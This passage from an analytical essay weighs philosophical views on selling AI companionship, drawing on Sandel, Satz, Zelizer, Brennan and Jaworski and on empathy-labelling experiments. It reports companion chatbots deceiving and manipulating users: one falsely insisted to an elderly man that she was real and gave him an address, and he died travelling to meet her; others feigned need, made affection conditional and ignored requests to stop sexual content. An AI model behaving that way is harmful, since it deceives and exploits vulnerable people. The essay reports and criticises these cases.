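However, behavior is better evidence about people than about chatbots. When a friend says he was worried about you, you know what it is like for a person to say that and mean it. A language model learns from text in which people say such things, so it could produce the sentence whether or not it was worried. Danaher is still right that critics shouldn't demand from machines a proof of sincerity that no human friend could supply.

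Lott and Hasselberger discuss two other, more modest defenses of AI friendship. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposes an "e-friendship" in which a person feels affection for a machine that feels none. Lott and Hasselberger reply that people can care about a dog for its own sake, so the comparison with pets doesn't support AI friendship. One-sided affection exists, but it lacks the reciprocity that a relational good requires.

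A different defense is that users know the exchange is artificial and help to create it. They choose the character, steer the conversation and supply most of the history. One Replika user, whose testimonial Lott and Hasselberger quote, has friends and family and says that his companion fills "some too quiet corners" of his life. He doesn't sound deceived, but knowing that the companion is artificial doesn't make it a second party to a relationship. A user who writes more of the character herself also leaves less for anyone else to contribute.

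The most radical defense is that intimacy is just an attachment a person relies on, whoever or whatever they are attached to. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a related view of empathy, on which what matters is whether the recipient feels cared for, comforted or validated. Symons and Sanwoolu would answer that a drug might someday remove the need for company and produce the same feelings without being a relationship. That is a good answer to someone who equates intimacy with a feeling, but it is less convincing about attachment, since people don't confide in a pill or look forward to telling it about their day.

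These defenses don't help a company that says it isn't selling relationships. If a robot can be a friend, companies can sell friends, and if intimacy is attachment, they already sell intimacy through monthly subscriptions. In either case, Sandel's objection to buying friends applies again. A company can't consistently argue both that its companions are real friends and that it isn't selling friendship.

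### If AI systems have interests or experiences

Lott and Hasselberger limit their argument to AI systems that existed when they wrote. If an AI system could suffer or enjoy anything, it would have a good of its own, even if it had been made for profit, and a user could sensibly care about it for its own sake. The seller would then face a more serious objection, because it would be hiring out a being that had never agreed to the work.

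Symons and Sanwoolu's argument from limited time would partly hold even if an AI system were conscious. A system that could talk to a million people at once would still give up nothing to talk to any one of them. It would also be unclear whether a user's friend was the underlying model, the copy running at that moment or the character. Experiences alone wouldn't make the system a friend, since a goldfish may have them too. Whether any AI system has interests or experiences is an open question, so anyone who relies on the claim that no relationship is being sold is taking a position on it.

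### The same message with a different label

Psychologists have studied the easier question of how much it matters to people whether they think a message came from a person or from AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a difficult situation and sent each a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The replies were labeled as coming from a person or from AI, and some of the labels were false. Participants felt more heard by the AI replies, but less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly canceled out when the labels were accurate, so participants felt equally heard by either.

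*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which AI wrote all the replies. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a Stanford class project by Zhao (2025), repeated one of the studies with a different AI model and found a somewhat larger gap. Even so, participants who thought AI had written the replies rated them above 8 out of 10 for empathy.

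Rubin and colleagues found that people rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic if they suspected that AI had helped with it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) labeled identical medical advice as the work of a human, an AI system or both. People rated the advice labeled as joint work no more empathic than the advice labeled as AI work. Sandel's example of the bought wedding toast relies on a similar reaction.

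Newer evidence is more mixed. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice for someone facing a breakup, labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no significant effect in the first experiment, though the researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions. A second experiment with more prominent labels found small effects. The actual author had a larger effect than the label, and AI-written advice scored about half a standard deviation higher for quality. But participants were judging advice meant for somebody else, and the researchers had deliberately chosen texts that sounded human.

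*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) found that support can help more when people think it comes from AI. In one experiment, participants imagined arriving late for work at a university bookstore, listened to a recording of a rude supervisor, and wrote about it to a supposed coworker or AI system. Everyone heard the same supportive message in return. People who thought it came from AI were less anxious afterward, partly because they worried less about what the listener thought of them. In a later experiment, people chatted with the same bot, and those who thought it was AI rated its support as more effective than those who thought it was a hotline worker did.

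The table gives the differences in standard deviations. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | People compared | What participants rated | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, study 1 | 700 | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 in favor of human |
| Rubin and colleagues, study 1a | 725 | Empathy of reply | 0.34 in favor of human |
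| Zhao | 272 | Empathy of reply | 0.47 in favor of human |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 1 | 641 | Quality of advice | Not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 2 | 500 | Quality of advice | 0.26 in favor of human |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, study 1 | 600 | Their own anxiety | 0.57 in favor of AI |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, study 2 | 1,099 | Their own anxiety | 0.30 in favor of AI |
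| Raveendhran and Foulk, study 5 | 294 | Effectiveness of support | 0.33 in favor of AI |

These results are more compatible than they look. In a pilot survey of 199 people, Raveendhran and Foulk found that participants expected humans to be much more capable than AI of both empathy and harsh judgment. Someone who thinks a person is listening may therefore feel both better understood and more exposed. But AI's advantage may not be large in practice. When 448 people had a brief real exchange with either a person or a chatbot, those with the chatbot were less afraid of judgment, but the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, stress or negative mood.

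These experiments suggest that it often matters to people whether a human is there, but they are only indirect evidence about the identity condition, which concerns who in particular the other person is. Most of them compared AI with a stranger, so they can't show how much the particular person matters. Raveendhran and Foulk's second study included both a coworker and a stranger from a support hotline, and found no significant difference between them. But the coworker was imaginary and had no history with any of the participants, so this result is not good evidence against the identity condition.

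Users' feeling of being understood doesn't show whether an AI companion can take part in a friendship, since a forged letter can also make its reader feel understood. Conversely, as *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out, the value of a parent's empathy doesn't depend on whether the child believes it is genuine.

Wenger and colleagues tested which replies people choose when they know who wrote them. Participants imagined events such as a father's death, and each time chose between a reply from a person and one from ChatGPT. In three studies, with 152, 196 and 195 people, they chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time on average, yet they rated the AI replies higher. Many people evidently want something from a human reply besides its quality, although the preference was modest. Every human reply came from a stranger who had written it in advance, so participants might have chosen a friend's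 reply much more often.

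## The view that payment and care can go together

For centuries, people have earned a living by providing company, teaching and care. Much of the argument so far rests on the assumption that people gave these to one another for free until companies began to charge for them. If wages didn't ruin the work of nurses and governesses, a monthly fee alone seems unlikely to be what is wrong with an AI companion.

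### From governesses to therapists

In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, a rich widow could hire a lady's companion, usually a gentlewoman with little money of her own, to live with her, read aloud and accompany her on visits. The companion's pay was typically called an allowance, which set her apart from the servants, who received wages. Governesses were also somewhere between family and staff. Jane Austen's novel *Emma* (1815) portrays their job in two ways. Miss Taylor, a governess for sixteen years, is more a friend than an employee, and the household is miserable when she leaves to marry. Jane Fairfax, who expects to need such a job, describes the agencies that place governesses as selling human intellect, if not quite human flesh.

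Few patients today think less of a nurse's kindness because she is paid. Hospitals and families hired nurses long before Florence Nightingale opened her training school in London in 1860, though nuns and female relatives did much of the work unpaid. Agencies in Japan rent out friends by the hour, and both the client and the friend know that the friend came for the money. This is probably the closest human equivalent to a companion app.

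Psychotherapy is a more useful comparison, because therapists themselves have argued about whether they sell friendship. In *Psychotherapy: The Purchase of Friendship* (1964), the psychologist William Schofield warned that a therapist who gave too little attention to a client's social life could become the client's permanent "best friend." He thought therapists' prestige had narrowed friendship, because people had come to believe that only a professional could give them the acceptance they needed. He wanted therapists to send clients back to the "natural supplies" of their own social world, which were free. Marian Sandmaier describes his argument in *Psychotherapy Networker* (1995).

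Sandmaier reports studies in which volunteers with no training as therapists helped troubled people about as much as therapists with up to 23 years of experience. This fits Schofield's view that much of the benefit comes from warmth and a willingness to listen. But Sandmaier doesn't conclude that friends could replace therapists. Few friendships survive months of draining talk about one person's troubles, and she thinks therapy works partly because it is so unlike friendship. In her account, the paid contract makes the help possible because it protects both people and lets the client fall apart without worrying about what she owes in return.

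An AI companion also lets a user talk about herself night after night without tiring anyone. But Schofield expected a good therapist to help clients need him less, and a company that depends on monthly renewals has little reason to want the same for its users. Therapists also earn more from clients who stay, which is one reason their profession has rules of conduct. The worry about buying a substitute for friends is evidently older than chatbots. The New Atlantis' *Psychotherapy and the Pursuit of Happiness* uses the phrase "artificial friendship" for therapy with a human.

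In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described flight attendants whose employer expected them to feel friendly toward passengers as well as smile at them. She called this emotional labor. Some attendants only acted friendly, while others tried to feel friendly, for example by thinking of a rude passenger as a frightened child. Hochschild worried that workers who did this all day would lose touch with what they really felt.

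In *The Purchase of Intimacy*, the sociologist Viviana Zelizer (2005) rejects the idea that routine displays of feeling necessarily damage workers and empty their relationships of meaning. She doubts that anyone has a single real self, since people properly feel one way as a parent and another as a lover. She also thinks that we sometimes owe one another a feeling we don't have, as when a nurse helps a dying patient by staying cheerful.

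If the software feels nothing, Hochschild's concern for the worker favors AI companions, because no worker has to fake affection. Zelizer's reply helps their case less. She can say that a nurse's cheerfulness is part of caring for the patient, but this only works if there is a person doing the caring. The history of paid care shows that money needn't drive out affection when a person is there to feel it, so someone can accept that history and still think a companion app contains no affection at all.

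### Which payments suit which ties

Zelizer calls the belief that money contaminates intimacy the "hostile worlds" view. Her evidence against it is how often people mix the two. Parents pay nannies and give their children allowances, immigrants send money home, and friends lend each other cash, and most of these relationships survive. She argues that they survive because people work at matching the form of payment to the relationship. For example, a man who gives a woman a diamond ring is proposing marriage, but his meaning would be unclear if he offered her the same value in cash.

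The same money can mean different things depending on the relationship it is part of. Patricia McAneney died in the World Trade Center in 2001, after almost twenty years with her partner, Margaret Cruz. The federal compensation fund doubled its award after Cruz described their household, but paid the money to McAneney's brother. This led to a dispute over whose loss the payment recognized. Cruz sued for a share, and a New York judge ruled that she was entitled to at least some of it.

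Therapists also have conventions about payment. Zelizer quotes a guide to legal issues by Reid, who recommends charging an ordinary fee in ordinary money. He warns against barter and special billing because they complicate treatment, and he worries that free or discounted sessions do too. His advice conflicts with the view that money always makes a relationship colder and less trustworthy, since that view implies that free sessions should be the safest.

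Replika's two ways of charging seem less odd in Zelizer's terms. A subscriber pays a company for a service, while a user who spends gems on something for her character may think of it as a present. But Luka invented the gems, sets their price and keeps the money either way. In Zelizer's cases, the people in a relationship negotiate what a payment means and can renegotiate it when something changes. A Replika user has to work out the meaning by herself, using categories that Luka chose.

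Friendships also grow out of paid work. LaRose and Storr's survey in *Three Forms of Friendship in the Market* (2023) found that 77% of respondents counted at least one person at work as a friend, and nearly 60% said their best friend at work was their best friend overall. These figures give only limited support to the view that payment and care can go together, because colleagues don't usually pay each other. The researchers' example of a hair salon, where business relies on personal connection, is closer to the case of someone who pays for company.

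Zelizer shows that love and money can coexist, but this leaves open how good the care is when many families start to buy it. In *For Love or Money* (2000), the economists Nancy Folbre and Julie Nelson argue that nobody can settle this in advance by deciding whether care is the right kind of thing to sell. A growing market brings risks and possible benefits, and the result depends on the market's conditions. An aide who has seen the same four clients for years may well grow fond of them, but she'll have less chance to if her agency sends her to a different house every morning and times her visits.

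Low pay may harm care more than payment itself does. In *For Love and Money*, Candace Howes, Carrie Leana and Kristin Smith find that American care workers earn less because they chose care work, get too little training and often leave, and that these poor jobs lead to poor care. In an interview published by the Russell Sage Foundation, a scholar partly blames the belief that love and money belong to separate worlds, saying it justifies "a distinct lack of respect and remuneration for work that involves love." If people expect care to come from the heart, an aide who asks for a raise seems greedy. Critics who want to protect care from the market should be careful not to hold down care workers' wages.

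### Would a free companion be any better?

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski go much further than Folbre and Nelson. In *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, a chapter of their book *Markets without Limits*, they argue that if people may have, use and give away something, they may also buy and sell it, except in special circumstances.

Brennan and Jaworski deny that anything is fine to give away but, by its nature, wrong to sell. They accept that some sales are wrong. In their view, nobody should sell tickets to a dog fight, but only because nobody should hold one, and a shop shouldn't sell or give a baseball bat to a man who says he is going to beat his girlfriend to death with it. They apply this test to kidneys, votes and places in line, and conclude that people may sell all three.

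To apply the test to companions, suppose a volunteer writes a companion program and gives it away with its code. A widower runs it on his own computer with no internet connection. Nobody charges him, shows him advertisements or reads what he types, and nobody can take the character away. If a complaint about AI companions still applies to this one, it can't be about selling.

| Complaint | Does it apply to the free companion? | Why |
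|---|---|---|
| The companion can't be a friend | Yes | The argument is about software, whoever owns it |
| It takes up time that would have gone to people | Yes | He may use it more, since he never gets a bill |
| Undemanding company makes friends seem demanding | Yes | This depends on how the companion behaves |
| If it has experiences, it never agreed to the work | Yes | Making it free doesn't supply its consent |
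| It tells the user what he wants to hear | Partly | Nobody profits, but he may prefer a flattering version |
| The user learns to collect and redeem closeness | Mostly no | A volunteer could copy the levels but has no upgrade to sell |
| Paying changes how he values attention | No | He pays nothing |
| Poorer users get advertisements and blurred photos | No | He does need a good enough computer |
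| A company can exploit or alter the relationship | No | No company controls it |

The test separates two parts of Sandel's objection. If the problem with a hired friend is that he comes for the money, the objection doesn't apply to the widower's companion, which, like the volunteer, isn't there for money. But the widower may still come to think of company as something he can switch on when he likes and off when he gets bored.

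The test can also make selling look less important than it is. Brennan and Jaworski accept that a market can make a bad thing worse, because people respond to incentives. The volunteer has no marketing budget and gains nothing if the widower stays up talking until two. A company that earns money from his attention may look for more widowers and learn how to keep them talking. If companions displace friends at all, selling companions could spread the damage much further.

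On the other hand, a seller can improve a product. Brennan and Jaworski imagine a harmful drug that people only give each other as gifts, and suggest that legal sellers might make a purer version to avoid lawsuits. The free companion has a similar weakness because nobody checks the user's age or fixes the program when it answers a suicidal message badly, and nobody is likely to compensate the user's family afterward.

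Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, objects to how Brennan and Jaworski set up the question. He distinguishes single exchanges, such as those at a garage sale, from a pervasive market, the social and legal institutions that govern how a society distributes a good. Anderson could tolerate a few sales of something and still object to organizing its supply around prices. On Rondel's account, showing that one widower may buy companionship he could have had for free tells us little about whether hundreds of companies should compete for lonely people's time. This seems right, although it shifts the argument from how money affects companionship to how an industry affects its customers.

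### Whether symbols matter

Many people would still find it sad or demeaning to pay for affection. Some critics say buying something shows that the buyer values it only as a means. Others say the sale sends a disrespectful signal whatever the buyer thinks, or that money puts distance between people who ought to be close. Brennan summarizes his and Jaworski's reply to such objections in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015).

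Brennan and Jaworski answer that the meaning of money is a convention, and that some conventions do too much harm to keep. Orphans are left to rely on charity when a society sees life insurance as a way to profit from death, and patients are left in pain when it sees anesthesia as contempt for God's will. People gave up both ideas, and Brennan and Jaworski think they should also give up their dislike of kidney sales if the sales would save lives and wrong nobody. By the same reasoning, if a companion comforts the widower and the only thing wrong with it is that a subscription looks pathetic, his neighbors should stop seeing it that way.

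The argument covers only purely symbolic objections, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many disputed sales combine symbolic harm with other kinds. Rondel adds that if weighing harms and benefits can oblige a society to drop a taboo, it can also oblige a society to adopt one against something it now sells freely. Brennan and Jaworski's principle would then support a stigma on companion apps if the apps did enough harm and the stigma reduced it.

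Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, agrees that symbolism alone can't make a sale wrong but thinks Brennan and Jaworski have misread their opponents. If his father bakes him a pie, treating it as a gift involves seeing a reason to thank his father, and this needn't symbolize anything. A cruel joke about his mother is disrespectful even in a culture that admires such jokes. In Layman's view, a sale can also treat something in a way it doesn't deserve, whatever onlookers take it to mean, though he leaves open which sales do.

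His argument is hard to apply to AI companions. A user might keep regenerating a character's reply until it is affectionate enough. Doing that to a girlfriend, if it were possible, would be horrible. With software there may be nobody to wrong, so a critic would have to say that the user is mistreating affection itself, or practicing an attitude he will later take toward people. The first claim is obscure, and the second is another untested prediction.

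Jonker discusses another attempt, by Booth, to find a meaning that doesn't depend on culture. According to Booth, anyone who accepts a market price communicates that the good can be compared with other goods. That may be so, but a subscriber who weighs Replika against a streaming service is comparing two pieces of software, and she can do that without thinking that her sister is comparable to either.

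### People with nobody to displace

Jacob Sparks (2017), in *Can't Buy Me Love*, a reply to Brennan and Jaworski, notes that their case rests on markets that improve the supply, quality or accessibility of a good. For AI companions, accessibility is the strongest argument of the three. A friend's company is usually better than an app's, but some people have no friend to call, and others have a daughter who calls on Sundays and nobody to talk to on other evenings. Some pupils have parents who can't explain algebra or pay for a tutor, and some families can't afford an aide. In *For Love and Money*, Suzanne Bianchi, Nancy Folbre and Douglas Wolf estimate that low-income families rely more on unpaid relatives for care than affluent families do.

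For these people, the alternative to an AI may be the television, or homework handed in blank, rather than a devoted friend or a skilled tutor. A companion that is much worse than a friend could still be an improvement, although experiments are needed to show whether lonely users do end up better off.

The argument is attractive because AI companions cost far less than human caregivers. If an hour of an aide's time from an American home care agency costs about $35, the $9.99 monthly price of Character.AI's c.ai+ plan would buy about 17 minutes of it, or 24 minutes at $25 an hour. A subscriber who talks to a character for an hour every evening pays about 33 cents an hour, roughly a hundredth of the aide's $35 rate, and a user of the free version pays nothing.

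The aide can help a man out of the bath, cook his lunch and notice that he didn't eat yesterday's. An AI character can do none of this, but it is available at three in the morning, when the aide has gone home. The aide's price includes the aide's livelihood, and a relative or a public program may pay it. The subscription price leaves out the phone and the effort of setting it up. Few people would hire an aide only to talk, so the ratio of the two prices mostly measures the cost of conversation, which is a small part of the aide's job.

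Critics also worry that the low price could weaken the case for paying people. If a county's aides spent the last 20 minutes of each visit chatting, at $35 an hour and 20 visits a month, the chat would cost about $233 a month per client. An official could replace it with c.ai+ subscriptions and save more than $220 of that. She might do so even if she thought the app was worse than the aide, because she could no longer be accused of leaving old people with nobody to talk to.

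In *Buying Care*, Folbre (2008) agrees with Zelizer that affection and calculation mix in surprising ways, but she is less optimistic about where markets are heading. She warns that their expansion can hurt children and people who are old, sick or disabled, because they often lack the money or independence to look after themselves as buyers.

This is a good reason to watch how public agencies use companions, but not to keep companions from people who are alone now. Opponents of public care have made a similar argument. According to the Russell Sage interview, many conservatives fear that if the state helps look after old people, their families will stop doing so. In both cases, some people go without help now so that others will feel obliged to provide better help later. An agency could avoid the problem by offering companions only in addition to the visits people already get, but then it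 wouldn't save any money.

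## The view that the wrong lies in vulnerable customers and powerful sellers

Whether a lonely person gains from an AI companion depends partly on how well she can judge it and how easily she can refuse it. Satz, who thinks Sandel overemphasizes what selling does to goods, bases her theory on the position of the people who trade. She calls a market noxious if it does badly enough on any of four measures, or on several together. The measures are weak agency and vulnerability, which describe people as they enter the market, and extreme harm to individuals and to society, which describe the results.

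### Satz's four measures

People have weak agency when they lack important information, can't foresee what a purchase will lead to, or depend on someone else to make it for them. Satz's example is a surrogate mother who has never been pregnant. When she signs the contract, she can't really know what giving up the baby will be like, so her signature is a poor reason to make her do it. All buyers are ignorant of something, and Satz worries most when that ignorance leads to serious harm. But as Hicks (2013) points out in *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets*, weak agency can count against a market even if nobody gets hurt. Satz mentions products aimed at young children and products that rely on deception.

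Vulnerable people need something so badly, or have such poor alternatives, that they will accept almost any terms. A desperately poor man who sells his land for a tenth of its value may be better off afterward, but Satz would still object to the price. Hicks adds a definition of exploitation from the philosopher Hallie Liberto, which requires the buyer to be vulnerable to that particular seller. A lonely man who opens an app store isn't yet vulnerable to Luka, the company that makes Replika, because he can choose from hundreds of other firms, but he becomes vulnerable after a year with one Replika character because only Luka can sell him that character.

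Satz sets a high bar for harm, since most markets hurt somebody. She means outcomes that leave people without a minimum of well-being or without a say in their own lives. A kind dictator could give people well-being but no say, and an AI companion could do something similar to a user who feels fine but can no longer manage an evening without it.

For Satz, a market harms society when it makes people less able to deal with one another as equals, for example by making some of them servile. She recommends looking at whole practices instead of single purchases. One poor family may gain by sending a child to work, but if many do it, adult wages fall and other families have to send their children too. AI companions might work the same way. A teenager who wants to go out on Friday has fewer people to call if most of her friends are at home talking to AI characters, even if she has never used one.

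### One app, three customers

Suppose an app costs $10 a month, remembers what its users tell it, and sends them a message each evening saying it missed them. Its customers include a divorced man of 45, a girl of 14 and a woman of 80 with advanced dementia.

The man knows that he is talking to software and can compare prices. His alternative to the product may be the television. He can't know how a year of use will affect him, but neither can researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, 2025) found that the link between companion use and well-being depends on how people use chatbots and on their offline social lives. By Satz's measures, he is buying a product of uncertain value, and that hardly makes the sale noxious.

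That could change without any change to the app. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes "emergent vulnerabilities," which develop through use and can't be fully specified beforehand. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them and made love conditional on how much the user invested. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. If our divorced man comes to feel that canceling would mean abandoning someone, he will accept terms he would have refused in his first week.

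The girl has weak agency from the start. She is still learning how friendship works, so she has less to compare the companion with. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports that the young adults interviewed described largely one-sided relationships in which they could concentrate on their own needs, and warns that this may make compromise with people seem less worthwhile. The man at least has decades of experience with compromise. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Satz's theory gives some support to such a rule even before anyone has measured the harm, because a product aimed at children can be objectionable without that harm.

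The woman with dementia may be unable to remember that the character is software, so she probably takes "I missed you" to mean that a person missed her, which is false. She is unlikely to have bought the app herself. Her son may have chosen it, partly because it makes him feel better about not visiting. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* treats the recipient's informed consent as indispensable, but she may no longer be able to give it.

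A diagnosis alone doesn't establish that a customer is vulnerable, though. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a trial in which eight people with early-stage dementia used a GPT-4 companion for about a month. They were able to assess it competently. They liked the novelty, wanted more meaningful conversation and stressed that it couldn't replace people.

The death of Thongbue Wongbandue shows how much harm can follow when a user's agency is weak. He was 76 and had possible cognitive difficulties after a stroke. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes his romantic chats on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie," a Meta chatbot that repeatedly assured him she was real and gave him an address. He fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train to meet her, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support. In letters seeking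 information for the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), two US senators cited his death and asked AI companies how they account for users who may not understand what an AI system is.

Satz recommends matching the remedy to the defect. Better information can help people with weak agency, while vulnerable people may need money or an alternative to the product. A warning that many users find the app hard to give up might help the divorced man, but it would do little for the woman, who may forget it within hours. Banning the app would protect her but also take it away from him, and Satz (2023) warns in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets* that a ban may drive a market underground.

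### Cruel companionship

Satz's book appeared years before companion apps and treats loneliness, if at all, as something customers already have when they buy. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that sellers have a reason to keep customers lonely. They adapt "cruel optimism", the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's phrase for an attachment to something that promises a good life but gets in the way of one.

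A woman subscribes to an AI companion because she wants to be less lonely. She may cancel if it helps her make friends, but she will probably renew if it comforts her every night and leaves her otherwise as isolated as before. A firm can therefore profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve, which Muldoon and Parke call the engagement-wellbeing paradox. They accept that her interests and the firm's overlap to some extent, since people value a service that pleases them, but the overlap ends where keeping her attached makes her worse off.

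Muldoon and Parke think companion apps can harm users in several ways at once. Constant affirmation teaches users to rely on the app to manage their feelings. The company can change the character's personality or add new charges without asking, and only the user can get hurt. Users also get less practice with human relationships, which take more work. They don't claim that all of this happens to every user.

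Their evidence is strongest on how companies use attachment to sell. They reproduce Replika advertisements and say that Luka has targeted lonely men and people with childhood trauma. They describe companions that sent unrequested voice messages, coyly remarking on how intimate this felt, and users had to pay to hear the messages. They also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found about 800 reports of Replika characters introducing sexual content and ignoring commands to stop. Rauh and colleagues add that Replika places the user's character behind the subscription screen and has it express pleasure at purchases. None of this shows that customers stay lonely for longer, which the paradox predicts.

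The paradox also works differently depending on how the company charges. With a flat subscription, a user who talks for five hours brings in no more money than one who talks for five minutes, and costs more to serve. The company only needs her to renew. Muldoon and Parke cite a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earned about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising. The company would then have a reason to want longer conversations, because advertisers would pay for the extra hours.

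### Public services and private comfort

Muldoon and Parke also blame governments. They argue that public investment in mental health services, community infrastructure and welfare is declining globally, and that companion apps are filling the gap. Someone who might once have joined a campaign to save a community center downloads an app instead, and loneliness starts to look like a personal problem that people can solve by buying a product.

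Cuts to services probably explain some of the demand for AI companions, but perhaps not most of it. The *International AI Safety Report* includes a survey of 404 regular companion users, whose main reasons for using them were fun and curiosity. The obvious test would be to compare places that cut services with places that kept them, which Muldoon and Parke don't do.

Companions could also cause cuts to public services. Satz argues that officials find it easier to reduce these services when they can buy private alternatives for their own families. She cites Susanna Loeb's research on a system in which school districts receive a state grant and may raise unlimited money of their own. Rich districts could then lose their reason to vote for the grant. Similarly, a legislator whose mother has a live-in aide may see little wrong with giving other people's mothers AI companions instead of aides.

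### The obliging girlfriend

Muldoon and Parke think companies make companions more appealing by drawing on stereotypes about who serves whom. They borrow Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy's idea of the "smart wife", a nurturing machine that is always available and avoids conflict. Companies gave early voice assistants female voices because people perceived those voices as more helpful and compliant. Companion apps go further by selling more intimacy at higher subscription tiers, from a partner that never asks for intimacy in return. In one study that Muldoon and Parke cite, men on Reddit enjoyed training their Replikas to be ideal girlfriends but also wanted them to be a little sassy.

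They make a parallel argument about race. Some apps let users choose an "exotic" ethnicity as they might choose a hairstyle. American popular culture has often portrayed Asian characters as efficient, docile and slightly mechanical, so an Asian robot girlfriend is already a familiar figure. The user gets the appearance of difference without the history or demands that might come with a real person.

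If men who get used to such companions expect the same from women, the harm will reach women who have never used the apps. That would be a harm to society in Satz's sense, and she similarly fears that widespread markets in women's sexual services could entrench stereotypes. Muldoon and Parke offer little direct evidence that users carry these expectations over. Male companions also complicate the account. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studies a Reddit community whose name suggests an interest in male partners rather than submissive women. But a boyfriend who never tires of listening is obliging too, so sellers may be offering everyone a servile companion and adjusting its gender to suit the customer.

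### Barbers, rivals and grown-ups

Many respectable businesses profit from needs that never go away. Barbers, for example, depend on hair growing back, but they don't make it grow. A monthly charge for companionship is therefore not, by itself, proof that the seller is doing something wrong.

Loneliness differs from hair because the seller may be able to make it worse without the customer noticing. Someone whose new glasses blur the page will take them back. But a companion could ease a user's loneliness tonight and leave them lonelier next year, and the user would still be grateful for tonight. The company might not notice the harm either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) warns that time spent and frequency of use can make a product look successful while hiding a loss of human contact. A company that kept whichever version retained the most subscribers might prolong their loneliness without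 meaning to.

Manipulation is a design choice, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which notes that one companion app, Flourish, showed none of the manipulative patterns under discussion. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that personal AI agents can improve with long use because they learn their users' preferences, and that Muldoon and Parke's criticism fits companion apps better. Muldoon and Parke leave out general-purpose chatbots because the companies that make them have different incentives.

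Companions may also be less addictive than critics fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, three weeks of assigned chatting is very different from a year of devoted, voluntary use.

Reputation and competition might also restrain sellers, but Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that they do. The company faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). However, it blamed high development costs, as Law360 reports in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December it announced a winning bid for its consumer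 platform of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The deal includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), which suggests that the company's customers were still valuable to a buyer.

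Competition works best on things customers can judge, such as price and voice quality. It does less for a woman who can't tell what she is talking to, or for a man who can't move his AI character to a rival company. Rivals may even compete by flattering him more.

The paternalism objection is harder for Muldoon and Parke than for Satz. They call attachments to AI companions "inherently unsatisfying," so they have to tell a satisfied user that she is mistaken. One member of the Reddit community compared choosing AI over human partners to choosing filet mignon over a gas station hot dog. She sounds capable of choosing, even if she may be wrong about men. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports that companion users in China also rejected the assumption that their attachment was unhealthy dependency. Critics could reply that dependent people often deny their dependency, but if they count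 every denial as a symptom, no user could prove them wrong.

The Chinese users accepted some safeguards but objected to "one-size-fits-all" restrictions that treated adults like minors and long-term users like casual ones. Satz would draw much the same distinctions. She can accept that a lonely adult is able to choose and still hold that his choice doesn't excuse a seller who hid something important or took advantage of his attachment.

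Satz herself is wary of paternalism. In her discussion of the *Titanic*, passengers could buy a cheaper ticket that didn't include a place in a lifeboat. She doesn't think their own safety is a strong reason to forbid that ticket. She worries more that employers could make their staff travel on it. By that reasoning, an adult should be free to choose an AI companion over a dating app, but an insurer that charged old people less if they accepted an app in place of an aide would be more like the employer.

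### Where the four views disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values, but the views also lead to different expectations about users and companies.

| Point in dispute | Selling companionship spoils it | No relationship is being sold | Payment and care can go together | Vulnerable customers, powerful sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a machine supply the good or a substitute? | A substitute, which may teach buyers to value the real good less | A substitute, at least while AI systems have no interests of their own | Useful help and comfort, but affection only if someone is there to feel it | Usually a substitute; the wrong is greatest when the buyer can't tell |
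| Does use displace people? | Yes, even among users with friends, who come to find them demanding | It may, even if users know the companion is software | Rarely for people who have nobody to call | Mostly among isolated or strongly attached users |
| Does revenue shape character? | Yes, toward giving users what they want instead of what is good for them | It may encourage sellers to exaggerate how much the companion cares | It depends on the terms, as it does for paid aides | Yes, toward keeping customers, especially those who can't judge or leave |
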